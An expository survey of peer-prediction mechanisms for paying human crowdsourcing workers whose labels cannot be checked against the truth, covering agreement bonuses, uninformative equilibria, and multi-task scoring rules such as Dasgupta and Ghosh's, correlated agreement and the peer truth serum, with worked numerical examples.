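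Almost all of this extra cost arises because the workers can misreport their signals. If the site could see the signals and only effort were hidden, expected pay would be 2.71, by Azrieli's formula for that case.

### How many workers, and how hard they should work

A worker who tries harder also becomes a better check on his colleagues. Azrieli proves that asking more effort of one worker raises his own expected pay and lowers everybody else's. The reduction can exceed the increase. With the quadratic cost function again, suppose that worker 1 exerts effort 0.3 and his colleague only 0.1. Worker 1's expected pay is then 0.84 and the colleague's is 0.09. If the principal asks the colleague for 0.3 as well, the colleague's pay rises to 0.34 and worker 1's falls to 0.34, so she gets better information while the total drops from 0.93 to 0.68.

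Average total pay is lowest, at 0.66, when the colleague's effort is about 0.24. If the principal only wants to pick the label that is more likely to be right, she can do no better with two reports than to follow the more accurate worker. She is then right 80% of the time whether the colleague's effort is 0.24 or 0.3, so the unequal arrangement gives her the same accuracy for less money. Worker 1 earns 0.40 on average and his colleague 0.26, although they are equally able. The colleague's label never affects the principal's decision; as Azrieli notes in the 2019 version of the paper, she hires him purely as a monitor.

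Azrieli gives a more general reason to treat equal workers unequally. Two workers with accuracies of 7/8 and 5/8 are more useful than two with 3/4 each, whatever decision the principal has to make. The extreme case makes this plausible, since one worker who is always right and one who guesses are clearly better than two who are each right three times out of four. But equal effort is typically cheaper, so the principal has to weigh better information against higher cost. Azrieli proves that close to any decision problem there is another in which equal effort is not the best choice for an even number of workers, whatever effort costs. This does not show that equal treatment is always a mistake.

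Spreading effort over many people is even worse. Suppose that effort costs e + e²/2, so the marginal cost is positive even at zero effort. Two workers who each exert an effort of 1/3 are 83% accurate and cost 2.89 in total. Six workers who each exert 1/9 supply the same total effort but are only 61% accurate. They would cost at least 4.07 even if the principal could check their labels against the truth, and their majority is right only about 70% of the time. Azrieli calculates that with this cost function, the principal should never hire more than six workers, whatever she needs the labels for.

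The third worker in the running example is worth hiring because he works as hard as the other two. Azrieli's warning applies to splitting a fixed amount of effort among more people.

### Checking against related items and later reviews

Sometimes no two workers label the same item, but their items are related, as when two graders mark different essays by the same student. If the two items in the running example have the same true label with probability s, two diligent workers match with probability ½ + 0.18(2s − 1), and a guesser still matches half the time.

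| Chance that the true labels coincide (s) | Smallest sufficient bonus | Expected pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.90 | 6.94 | 4.47 |
| 0.75 | 11.11 | 6.56 |
| 0.60 | 27.78 | 14.89 |
| 0.55 | 55.56 | 28.78 |

At s = 0.5 the items have nothing to do with each other and no bonus works. Azrieli sketches the same extension and reaches the same conclusion, that the cost grows without limit as the subjects become unrelated. (The formula he prints has a slip, since the probabilities behind it add up to 2, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

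*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) places tasks along a line, where nearby tasks are likely to have the same answer and distant tasks have nearly independent answers. A worker who makes the effort, at cost c, learns the answer to his task for certain. If he is compared with a diligent colleague at distance d, he needs a bonus for agreement of 2c × exp(λd), where λ measures how quickly answers change along the line. His expected pay is c × (1 + exp(λd)). This is twice his effort cost when both work on the same task, and the bonus grows exponentially with the distance between their tasks.

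When dividing up a project, the principal would learn most by spreading her workers across the line, but they are cheaper to motivate when they work close together. Ichihashi and colleagues look for contracts under which working is the only outcome rational workers could reach. Under those contracts, the best fixed assignment puts the tasks closer together, and closer to the principal's own expertise, than she would choose if she cared only about learning.

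A check can also come from people who have seen the first label. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) studies an analyst whose report passes through a series of reviewers before he is paid. The reviewers want the final answer to be right, so they need no bonus. Ye compares rewarding the analyst if the final report turns out to be correct with rewarding him if it matches his own.

Suppose the analyst is a worker from the running example, and reviewers keep 95% of his correct labels and repair 70% of his mistakes. The final label is then right 95% of the time if he was right and 70% of the time if he was wrong, so it is weak evidence about his work. To motivate him, a bonus for a correct final label has to be 13.33, while a bonus for agreement between the first and final labels has to be only 5.13. If the reviewers repair 30% of his mistakes instead, the bonus for a correct final label has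 to be 5.13 and the bonus for agreement 13.33. Ye proves that, as long as both bonuses can motivate the analyst, agreement needs the smaller one exactly when the reviewers repair at least half of his mistakes.

The same formula applies to a colleague who labels the item independently with an accuracy of 0.8. He agrees with 80% of the worker's correct labels and disagrees with 80% of the wrong ones, so the bonus is again 5.56. A reviewer who copies every label always agrees, so a bonus for agreeing with him gives the worker no reason to make an effort.

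### Which information money can buy

So far there have been only two labels and two possible reports. In *Delegated expertise*, Azrieli allows any number of true labels, lets workers learn about them in different ways, and asks which kinds of information a principal can buy. She can't buy a certain kind of work if some worker can use less effort to produce reports that follow the same statistical pattern alongside the others' reports, because her payments depend only on the reports and he would earn just as much. Azrieli proves in the 2019 version of *Monitoring experts* that if no worker has such a shortcut, one contract can deter every way of cheating at once.

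The obstacle never arises when there are only two possible true labels and every worker's signal carries some information. The principal can then pay workers to reach any level of accuracy they are capable of, whatever their costs, though the payments may be enormous.

Azrieli gives an example in which it arises with three true labels. Suppose equal numbers of essays are poor, middling and good, and two graders each report "fail" or "pass". The principal wants each grader to work hard enough to behave as in the middle column of this table.

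| True quality | Chance of "fail" with the intended work | Chance of "fail" with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Middling | 1/2 | 1 |
| Good | 1/4 | 0 |

If one grader works as intended and the other takes the shortcut, both report "fail" on 7/24 of the essays, as often as if both had worked as intended. The frequencies of the other combinations of reports don't change either. If the shortcut takes less effort, no contract can prevent it. The frequencies stay the same because a grader who works as intended fails middling essays at a rate exactly halfway between his rates for poor and good ones, so the other grader can be wrong more often about poor essays and make up for it on the middling ones.

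Hiring three graders instead of two solves the problem. Two honest graders both fail 9/16 of poor essays, 1/4 of middling ones and 1/16 of good ones. The middling figure is no longer halfway between the other two, so the shortcut would change how often all three graders agree.

Azrieli also proves that if the principal can buy one set of signals, she can buy any more informative set. So if she fails to buy the information she wants, she may have asked for signals that were not informative enough. More accurate workers are better checks on one another, as in the two-label model.

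### Second opinions

Agreement can also motivate experts when no contract rewards it. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) consider a customer who doesn't know which service he needs. An expert can find out only by making an effort that the customer can't see. As Azrieli describes the model, the customer sometimes keeps asking experts until two recommendations match, and then buys from one of those two experts. An expert who guesses is less likely to make the sale.

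The profit on that sale works like the bonus in a labelling contract. If experts compete on price, the profit shrinks, and so does their incentive to diagnose accurately. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky show that the market works better when price controls limit this competition.

In *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025), the fee is fixed and a client hires one of the experts she has consulted. An honest expert will probably be in the majority, which is usually right, but he then has many rivals for the job. If he misreports, he is less likely to be right but has fewer rivals if he is right. Honesty is usually the better choice for him, and the client does best to ask experts one at a time and hire as soon as she can.

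Paying for agreement can be useful even when the outcome is sometimes observed. Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, study a principal who needs two noisy signals about a project and sees how it turns out only if she undertakes it. She can ask one expert for both signals or two experts for one each. A single expert is reluctant to gather the second signal because it might contradict the first and cost him his reward, so his rent for two signals is more than twice his rent for one. With two experts, the best contract pays each only if his report agrees with both the outcome and the other expert's report, and this costs the principal less than hiring one expert for both signals.

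However, one expert is better than two if the experts can collude and the principal can also secretly bribe one of them to contradict the other. In the running example, she might be tempted to do this when two workers are about to report the same label, because she would owe them a total of 11.11. If she pays one of them slightly more than his 5.56 to change his report, she owes the other nothing.

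## Why an equilibrium without effort always exists

The bonus calculations so far assume that a worker expects his colleague to work. Suppose instead that he expects her to write A on every item without looking. He then does best by writing A on every item too, so his own signal is useless to him. In the running example, he earns the full bonus of 5.56 per item with no effort. She is in the same position, so neither gains by being the only one to look. If both worked honestly, each would earn an average bonus of 3.78 per item, or 2.78 after subtracting 1 for effort, which is half as much.

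Workers have more to gain from skipping the work when one label is much more common than the other. On the moderation site, where 95% of images are acceptable, the cheapest contract pays 13.45 for a match on "acceptable" and 45.03 for a match on "objectionable". Two moderators who flag every image without looking each collect 45.03 per image, while honest work leaves them 10.36.

### The proof

The principal can't rule out an equilibrium without effort if her payments depend only on what the workers report. Azrieli gives a short proof for any number of workers and any finite list of permitted reports.

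1. Suppose that everyone except one worker idles. The others may write the same label every time or choose at random, but their reports have no connection with the true label, since they have learned nothing about it.
2. The remaining worker's average pay for a given report depends on the contract and on how likely each combination of the others' reports is. Looking at the item tells him nothing about those likelihoods. Each report therefore earns him the same on average whether his signal is A or B.
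3. He is now in the same position as a worker hired alone. Working costs him 1 and can't raise his pay, so he does best to idle too.
4. With effort out of the picture, each worker only has to pick a report. This smaller game has finitely many choices, and a theorem of John Nash guarantees that every such game has at least one equilibrium, although the players may have to choose at random.
5. In that equilibrium nobody gains by changing his report (step 4), and nobody gains by starting to work (step 3). It is therefore an equilibrium of the original game, and nobody in it makes any effort.

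In the running example, step 4 yields three such equilibria: both workers always write A, both always write B, or both toss a coin for each item.

Azrieli adds that the result still holds if idle workers have some free information about the item. If all the others ignore their information, a worker has no reason to use his own.

Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove a more general version. They compare the real game with a simpler one in which the players have no private information and only choose reports. Every equilibrium of the simpler game corresponds to an equilibrium of the real game in which the reports reveal nothing, and vice versa. A contract can therefore avoid these uninformative equilibria only if the simpler game has no equilibrium at all. A prize for naming the highest number would meet this condition, because any number can be beaten,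 but it would be no use for a task like labeling photographs. Waggoner and Chen found no mechanism in the literature that avoids uninformative equilibria, and left finding a useful one as an open problem.

Having the workers report in turn doesn't remove the equilibrium without effort either. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) studies a market that takes predictions one at a time and scores each against a later one. It shows that everyone repeating the same uninformative prediction is still an equilibrium. If one person deviates, the next has no reason to follow him as long as she expects her successors to go back to the repeated prediction.

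The proof depends on step 1. If the principal has some labels she knows to be correct, a worker's effort can raise his pay even when no one else makes an effort, and she may be able to remove the equilibrium without effort.

### Why two workers prefer it

The theorem shows only that an idle equilibrium exists, and that equilibrium might pay badly. But with two workers who can report only A or B, any contract that makes honest work an equilibrium also makes always reporting A and always reporting B equilibria, and each worker prefers at least one of these to honest work.

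Azrieli states this result without a full proof, but the reasoning is short. For each label the colleague might report, matching it must pay more than contradicting it. Otherwise a worker would do better to report one label every time, or to report the opposite of his signals. So if the colleague always reports A, the worker does best to report A too, and the same goes for B. An honest worker's expected pay is a weighted average of the payments for the four possible pairs of reports. The largest of these payments is for a match, so if both workers always report the label in that match, they earn at least as much as they would from honest work, without any effort.

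In Azrieli's example, the two labels are equally likely and effort e costs 10e². The principal wants e = 0.25, which makes each worker right 75% of the time. Her cheapest contract pays 10 for a match. Two honest workers match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so each is paid 6.25 on average, or 5.625 after subtracting the 0.625 cost of effort. Two workers who have agreed to write A each get 10 without any effort.

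### A third message

Azrieli shows how the principal can reverse this ranking at almost no cost. The principal lets the workers send a third message, φ, in addition to the labels A and B. By sending φ, worker 1 bets that worker 2 will report A, and worker 2 bets that worker 1 will report B. In each cell below, worker 1's payment comes first.

| | Worker 2 sends A | Worker 2 sends B | Worker 2 sends φ |
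|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 sends A | 10 + λ, 10 + λ | λ, λ | 0, 0 |
| Worker 1 sends B | λ, λ | 10 + λ, 10 + λ | 0, 10 + δ |
| Worker 1 sends φ | 10 + δ, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both constants are slightly above zero, and λ has to lie between 5δ/8 and δ. Take δ = 0.10 and λ = 0.08.

If both workers plan to write A every time, worker 1 can send φ instead and get 10.10 rather than 10.08. If both plan to write B, worker 2 can do the same. Neither plan is an equilibrium any more, because λ is smaller than δ.

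An honest worker earns more by reporting his signal than by reporting φ. Suppose worker 1 has done the work and his signal is A. His colleague then reports A with probability 0.625, so reporting φ earns worker 1 an average of 0.625 × 10.10 = 6.31. Reporting A earns him 0.625 × 10 + 0.08 = 6.33, since he gets the 0.08 even if the labels differ. The lower limit on λ ensures that reporting A earns more than reporting φ.

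Idle equilibria still exist, as the theorem requires. Both workers can send φ and get 1 each. They can also toss coins to choose between A and B, which pays 5.08 on average and is the best that idle workers can now do in equilibrium. Honest work leaves them 5.705. The principal's cost rises by only λ per worker, and she can make λ as small as she likes.

The running example needs a bonus slightly above 5.56, because at 5.56 two coin-tossers earn 2.78 each, the same as two honest workers. At a bonus of 6, honest workers earn 3.08 each and coin-tossers 3.00, and the third message then works if λ lies between 0.68δ and δ.

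This remedy is fragile, though. A worker who betrays an agreement to write A gains 0.02, and his colleague loses 10.08. Two people who know each other, or who expect to work together again, would probably keep the agreement. The principal can make betrayal more tempting only by raising both constants, and she has to add more than 1.67 to each worker's average pay for a betrayer to gain 1.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, use a larger group instead of an extra message. They fine a person whenever all the *others* send the same report. Nobody can influence what the others report, so the fine doesn't change anyone's best choice. Everyone writing A is still an equilibrium, but everyone in it pays the fine. Members of a large honest group rarely pay it, because they rarely all agree. For one rather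 unfavourable prior, they calculate that 30 people are enough. The method fails with two people, because "all the others" is then a single person and the fine always applies.

Their theorem covers people who already hold an opinion, and effort makes the task harder. In the running example with three workers, a diligent worker's two colleagues agree 68% of the time if they are diligent too, whereas two coin-tossers agree only 50% of the time. Diligent workers would therefore pay the fine more often. A larger group and a larger bonus can make up for this.

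Two workers can also look carefully at every item and then both report the opposite of what they saw. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) proves, for a scheme that pays for agreement, that this is an equilibrium with the same effort and pay as honest work. In the running example, the principal would get labels that are wrong 80% of the time and could not tell from the reports alone. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) points out that she could tell the two cases apart if one label were more common and she knew which.

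### The truth as a meeting point

The idle equilibria require workers to settle on the same label, which may be hard if they can't communicate. Azrieli appeals to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 argument that people who have to coordinate without talking tend to choose whatever stands out, a *focal point*. If neither A nor B stands out, two idle workers match only half the time. But both can look at the item, so the true label becomes the focal point, and each may be willing to spend effort to find it.

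The argument is strongest in the ESP Game, an online game that collected labels for over 100 million images. Two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen note that the game pairs players at random, so the image is the only thing they can coordinate on. Blind guesses also rarely match, because there are so many words to choose from. Having only two labels gives much less protection against guessing. With ten equally likely labels, the running example's accuracy of 0.8 and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, diligent workers would match 64% of the time and uncoordinated guessers 10%. At a bonus of 5.56, workers would then net 2.58 from honest work and 0.56 from guessing, whereas with two labels they would net 2.78 from either.

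Each worker also has to be fairly sure that the other will work. Suppose he believes that his colleague works with probability p and otherwise writes A. Working is then better for him than writing A only if the bonus is at least 1/(0.68p − 0.5).

| Chance that the colleague works | Smallest sufficient bonus |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.56 |
| 0.95 | 6.85 |
| 0.90 | 8.93 |
| 0.80 | 22.73 |
| 0.75 | 100.00 |
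| 0.73 or less | none |

If he thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that she is writing A without doing the work, no bonus will get him to work, because a larger bonus also raises his reward for doing the same. His doubt matters much less if he can't predict which label an idle colleague would choose. The smallest bonus that gets him to work is then 5.56/p, or 6.94 when p is 0.80. So the focal-point argument depends heavily on neither label being the obvious choice.

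Often one label is focal, meaning it is the obvious one for everyone to report. On the moderation site everyone knows that most images are acceptable. Much smaller differences can be enough, as Gao, Mao and colleagues found in an online experiment described in *Trick or Treat*. Groups of three played 20 rounds in which each player privately received one of two kinds of candy and then claimed to have one of them. A player earned 1.50 if his claim matched that of another player chosen at random, and 0.10 if it didn't. One candy turned up 55% of the time. The players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. In 36% of the games everybody ended up claiming the more common candy, and in under 4% everybody ended up honest. In the exit survey, players said they did this on purpose once they noticed which candy was more likely. Honesty took no effort here, since each player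 already knew which candy he had. Miller and colleagues had expected people to find honesty focal, partly because they can rarely communicate and partly for ethical reasons.

A small tilt can also grow by itself when workers' impressions lie on a continuous scale. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies this setting, with workers who choose a cut-off between two labels. Contracts that reward honesty when only two impressions are possible can fail here.

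Suppose two graders earn a flat bonus whenever they agree. Their impressions of essays follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, and each passes 69% of essays. If an essay falls exactly on one grader's borderline, the other passes it with probability 0.60, so the first is more likely to earn the bonus by passing it too. She therefore lowers her cut-off until she passes 80% of essays. The second grader's best reply is to pass 92%, and the first grader's best reply to that is to pass 99%. By that point they have hardly any reason to read the essays.

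Repetition gives workers time to discover such strategies, and rational learning does not guarantee honesty. Feng and colleagues consider *no-regret* learners, who in the long run earn on average at least as much as they would have by sticking to any single strategy, such as honesty or always writing A. They prove that for every contract that bases pay on a fixed number of recent rounds, some pairs of no-regret learners never settle on honest reports. In the proof, the pair follows a sequence of reports fixed in advance and chosen so that neither has any regret.

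They also have a more hopeful result. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, pairs of certain simple learners who favour whatever has paid best so far end up either both reporting honestly or both reversing their signals. But these learners get their signals without effort, so the result doesn't show that experience would teach anyone to make an effort.

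Finally, many workers can communicate. Vaughan, in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, describes a study in which over 10,000 online workers reported whom they were in contact with. A large share seemed to have no contacts, but there was a substantial network among the rest. Gray, Suri and colleagues, in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, found that such workers help one another find well-paid tasks and reputable employers. Neither study is about agreeing on false answers, but workers who share tips about good employers could as easily share the advice "always write A". Random pairing, as in the ESP Game, doesn't stop workers from following a convention they have all read on a forum.

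### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Authors who say that a contract "induces" or "implements" effort can mean different things. In the weakest sense, working is *an* equilibrium. Azrieli defines implementing this way, and the bonus of 5.56 achieves only this. In a stronger sense, working is the *best-paid* equilibrium, and in the strongest, it is the *only* equilibrium.

The word "focal" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. For Schelling, a focal point is whatever people expect one another to choose. Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium focal if everyone earns strictly more in it than in any other equilibrium. The higher pay may attract people to that equilibrium, but they still have to work out which one it is and trust the others to do the same.

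| Goal in the running example | If the principal sees only two reports | If she also sees the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Working is an equilibrium | Bonus of 5.56 for a match | Bonus of 3.33 for a correct label |
| Working is the best-paid equilibrium | Slightly larger bonus and a third message (honesty ties with reversing both signals) | Any bonus above 3.33 |
| Working is the only equilibrium | Impossible | Any bonus above 3.33 |

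The last column is simple because a worker whose pay depends on the truth doesn't have to care what his colleague does. In contract theory, the principal usually observes some result of the work, so the strongest goal is realistic there. *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) lets team members choose between two public messages, "collaborate" and "monopolize", which determine their bonuses if the project succeeds. If the workers rule out, step by step, choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, only full effort remains. Yuan's extra messages resemble Azrieli's φ, but they can achieve more because the principal sees whether the project succeeded.

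The choice of goal can also change what the principal should do. In *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2021), the principal divides workers into groups and observes a signal of each group's joint performance. She always uses all her monitoring capacity if work has to be the only equilibrium, but not always if she accepts it as one of several.

Ichihashi and colleagues also look for contracts that make work the only possible outcome, even though their workers check one another. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their principal has some expertise of her own and so doesn't depend on the reports alone.

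Azrieli shows that some cost functions leave honest workers only one positive level of effort, but the idle equilibria still exist. When several levels of effort are possible, the workers all prefer the highest. So among equilibria where workers are honest and exert effort, the principal has more reason to worry that they will work harder than she wanted than that they will work less.

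## Correcting for chance agreement across many tasks

The contracts so far treat each item on its own, so they reward agreement reached without effort as well as honest agreement. A principal who buys many labels can tell the two apart, because workers who always write the same label also agree about unrelated items. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this difference in a payment rule that rewards agreement about the same item and deducts the agreement that the two workers would reach on unrelated items.

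### Subtracting blind agreement

In their set-up every worker labels several items, and several workers label each item. To score one worker's label on one item, the principal takes four steps.

1. She picks a colleague who labelled the same item.
2. She gives the worker one point if their labels match.
3. She picks one item that only the worker labelled and one that only the colleague labelled.
4. She subtracts a point if their labels on those two separate items match.

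She then adds up the worker's scores and pays a fixed amount per point. In step 3, she can instead use several separate items and subtract the agreement expected from how often each worker gives each answer. If each of them writes A on 70% of the separate items, she subtracts 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Both methods give the same average score.

| Pair in the running example | Score of +1 | Score of 0 | Score of −1 | Average |
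|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diligent workers | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One diligent, one guessing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both always write A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The general formula takes a few lines. Let p be the accuracy of two diligent workers, and P(A) and P(B) the shares of items whose true labels are A and B. Each worker writes A with probability a = p·P(A) + (1 − p)·P(B). They agree on a shared item with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and on separate items with probability 1 − 2a(1 − a), so the average score is

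2[a(1 − a) − p(1 − p)] = 2(p − a)(p − (1 − a)).

The first bracket on the right equals (2p − 1)P(B) and the second equals (2p − 1)P(A), which gives

2(2p − 1)²P(A)P(B).

In the running example this is 2 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.18. (Dasgupta and Ghosh drop the factor 2 in the last lines of their first derivation but keep it in a later proof. The factor doesn't affect the results, since the principal chooses the price of a point.) If the two workers have different accuracies p and q, (2p − 1)(2q − 1) replaces the square. A worker therefore gains more from his own accuracy when his colleague is accurate.

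On the moderation site with workers who are right 80% of the time, the rule also removes a worker's temptation to write "acceptable" when an image looks objectionable to him. A diligent colleague will call that image objectionable only 30% of the time, but she calls just 23% of all images objectionable. Writing "objectionable" therefore earns him 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07 points on average, and writing "acceptable" loses him the same amount. But a diligent worker there averages only 0.034 points per image, and the average approaches zero as the share of images with the same correct label approaches 100%.

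### What the theorems promise

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working and reporting honestly on every item is an equilibrium, even if workers differ in accuracy and can treat each of their items differently. The theorem has two conditions on how the principal assigns the work.

First, with one separate item per score, each of a worker's reports must count toward exactly one reward and exactly one deduction. If one of a moderator's reports never counted toward a deduction, he would do best to write "acceptable" on that image without looking, because this matches a diligent colleague 77% of the time, while honest work matches only 68% of the time. Second, the worker must expect equally good colleagues on all his items, or he would put in less effort where he expected a poor one. Assigning people at random ensures this. Dasgupta and Ghosh also give an assignment in which a worker and the colleague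 who checks him share only one item. It works if the number of items is at least the square of the number that each worker labels, so workers who label 20 items each need a batch of at least 400.

Their second theorem is that no other equilibrium pays any worker more. It assumes that workers can't tell the items apart until they make the effort to examine them. Suppose a worker writes A with probability x when he sees A, and B with probability y when he sees B. His average score is the honest score multiplied by x + y − 1 and by his colleague's value of the same expression. The expression is 1 for an honest worker, 0 for anyone who ignores his signal and −1 for anyone who always reverses it. The product of the two values can't exceed 1, so no pair can average more than two honest workers.

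Workers earn as much when everyone reports the opposite of their signal as when everyone reports truthfully, and both are equilibria. Dasgupta and Ghosh call the reversed strategy unnatural and risky, and note that it pays less if some workers always report truthfully. Equilibria in which workers make no effort also remain, as they must when pay depends only on reports, but workers now earn nothing in them.

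The new rule makes a worker's doubts about whether his colleague will work much less damaging. No flat bonus for agreement, however large, can overcome serious doubts. Under the new rule, he scores zero on average if he doesn't work and 0.18p if he does, where p is the probability that she works. Paying 5.56/p per point is therefore enough to motivate him for any p above zero. At p = 0.5, that is 11.11 per point.

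Dasgupta and Ghosh go further and argue that workers can't settle on mixing work with blind guessing, since anyone who believes a colleague sometimes works would score more by always working. Their argument considers only scores, not the cost of effort. At a price of 11.11, two workers who each examine half of their items have no reason to change, because the extra pay from examining one more item equals the cost of the effort. This equilibrium is fragile because if either worker examined slightly more, the other would want to examine everything.

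The assumption that items look alike is easier to defend for anonymous homework than for a mixed set of tasks. If workers can see which items are hard, they have a reason to skip those, and Dasgupta and Ghosh leave that case open. Workers may also coordinate on a visible feature unrelated to the true label.

### More than two labels

With three or more labels, workers can confuse some labels more easily than others, and subtracting chance agreement may then reward them for being vague. Suppose workers label the emotion in a photograph as joyful, happy or sad, and two diligent workers see the following.

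| | Colleague sees joyful | Colleague sees happy | Colleague sees sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker sees joyful | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Worker sees happy | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Worker sees sad | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Honest workers agree on 76% of photographs and would agree on 37.5% of unrelated ones, so they average 0.385 points. If both write "happy" whenever they see either joyful or happy, they agree on 92% and would agree by chance on 50%, so they average 0.42. They earn more, but the principal loses the distinction between joyful and happy that she is paying for.

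Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explain the problem with a table of differences. For each pair of labels, they take the probability that two workers see that pair and subtract the probability that they would do so by chance. In this example, the difference for joyful and happy is 0.08 − 0.0625 = 0.0175, so these labels occur together more often than chance would explain. They prove that the simple rule works when only identical labels occur together more often than by chance. They also found that the grades students gave one another on a large online-course platform did not meet that condition.

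Their remedy, *correlated agreement*, checks whether two labels go together more often than by chance, instead of whether they match. A worker who writes "joyful" now gets his point on a shared photograph if his colleague writes either "joyful" or "happy", and he loses a point if their labels on separate photographs go together. Honest workers average the sum of the positive differences in the table, which is 0.42. No strategy can beat this, because any strategy only chooses how much of each difference to count, and honesty counts all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. Someone who reports without looking averages zero, because he counts every difference in a row or column equally, and each row and column sums to zero.

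Merging "joyful" and "happy" also earns 0.42, so workers no longer gain from it, but they don't lose either. Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee *informed truthfulness*. No strategy pays more than honest reporting, and reporting without a signal pays strictly less, but some informed misreporting may pay the same. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition that rules out such ties: no two labels may go together with exactly the same set of labels, as "joyful" and "happy" do. Grades from one to five would meet this condition if each grade went together only with itself and its neighbours, since a one would go with ones and twos, and a two with ones, twos and threes.

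The principal has to know which labels tend to occur together, though not how strongly. If she doesn't know this, she can estimate it from the workers' reports, but then the guarantee is only approximate and requires a large batch of tasks.

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, divide the reward for a match by the label's frequency instead of subtracting chance agreement. If a label makes up a share R of all reports in the batch, a worker who writes it scores 1/R − 1 when his colleague writes it too and −1 when she doesn't. On the moderation site, a match on "objectionable" scores 1/0.23 − 1 = 3.35 points and a match on "acceptable" scores 0.30. Someone who writes a label without looking matches a share R of the time, so he averages R × (1/R) − 1 = 0 whichever label he writes.

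An older version of this method used label frequencies that the principal fixed in advance, so workers could agree to always report the rarest label and collect its large reward. When the frequencies come from the reports, a label that everyone reports has a frequency of 1, and a match on it earns 1/1 − 1 = 0.

Dividing also removes the gain from merging labels. If a worker who sees joyful writes "joyful", he matches his colleague 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. If he writes "happy", he does so 1.28 times as often. If both workers merge the labels, the ratio becomes the average of these, 1.84. Radanovic and colleagues prove that honesty pays best if a worker's signal raises the probability of the same label for his colleague by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other label. They call this the *self-predicting condition*, and it can hold even when workers confuse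 labels quite often.

But the frequencies have to come from enough items. When the principal uses only two, the average score is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's. In the photograph example, the average scores are as follows.

| Rule | Both honest | Both merge joyful and happy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.385 | 0.420 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Peer truth serum, 3 items | 0.621 | 0.630 |
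| Peer truth serum, 4 items | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| Peer truth serum, very many items | 1.120 | 0.840 |

Different rules score in different units, so scores can only be compared within a row. Rare labels require larger batches. Radanovic and colleagues measure confusion between labels on a scale from 0 to 1, on which "joyful" and "happy" reach 0.2. If the rarest label has a probability of 5%, ten items are enough for confusion of up to 0.19, 30 items for 0.55 and 100 items for 0.96. Each worker needs to label only one item, because the frequencies are calculated from everyone's labels.

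### Shirking as noise

Each of these rules pays for some form of *statistical dependence*, the extent to which one worker's report helps to predict the other's. A worker who reports carelessly or dishonestly adds noise to his signal, which statisticians call *garbling*, and a worker who doesn't look at the item at all reports only noise. Without further information about the item, a worker can't make his report a better predictor of his colleague's report than his signal was.

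Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, describes a general method that she developed with Grant Schoenebeck. The principal picks a measure of dependence between two workers' reports that is zero when the reports are unrelated and never rises when somebody garbles a report. She then pays each worker an amount that equals this measure on average. Kong calls such a rule *dominantly truthful* because honest reporting earns a worker at least as much as any other strategy, whatever his colleague does.

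The best-known measure with both properties is Claude Shannon's *mutual information*. For each pair of reports, one takes the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurs than it would by chance, and then averages over all pairs. Two diligent workers in the running example send each matching pair with probability 0.34 and each mismatched pair with probability 0.16, and chance would make each 0.25. Using logarithms to base 2, the result is

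0.68 × log(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 × log(0.16/0.25) = 0.096 bits.

If either of them guesses, it is 0.

The principal can't pay this amount exactly because she sees only the reports, not the probabilities behind them. If she treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, she overpays. On a batch of two items, she would credit two guessers with 0.25 bits on average and two diligent workers with 0.28. The error shrinks as the batch grows, but it doesn't reach zero for any finite batch. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* therefore describes a mechanism built on estimates of this kind as truthful only as the number of questions goes to infinity.

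In 2020 Kong found a measure that avoids the problem. It is the *determinant* of the two-by-two table that lists the probabilities of the four possible pairs of reports, which is the product of the entries on one diagonal minus the product of the entries on the other. For two diligent workers the determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, and if either guesses, it is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0. Misreporting multiplies it by x + y − 1, the same factor as before, which lies between −1 and 1. With two labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh's average score is exactly twice the determinant.

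Kong's rule pays the square of the determinant, which matters when a colleague reverses her signals. An honest worker would then average −0.18 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and would do better to reverse his own signals. The squared determinant is the same whether or not she reverses hers, so under Kong's rule the worker can report honestly without forming any view about how she reports.

This guarantee covers reporting but not effort. If the colleague doesn't look at the items, the determinant is zero whatever the worker does, so his effort would go unrewarded.

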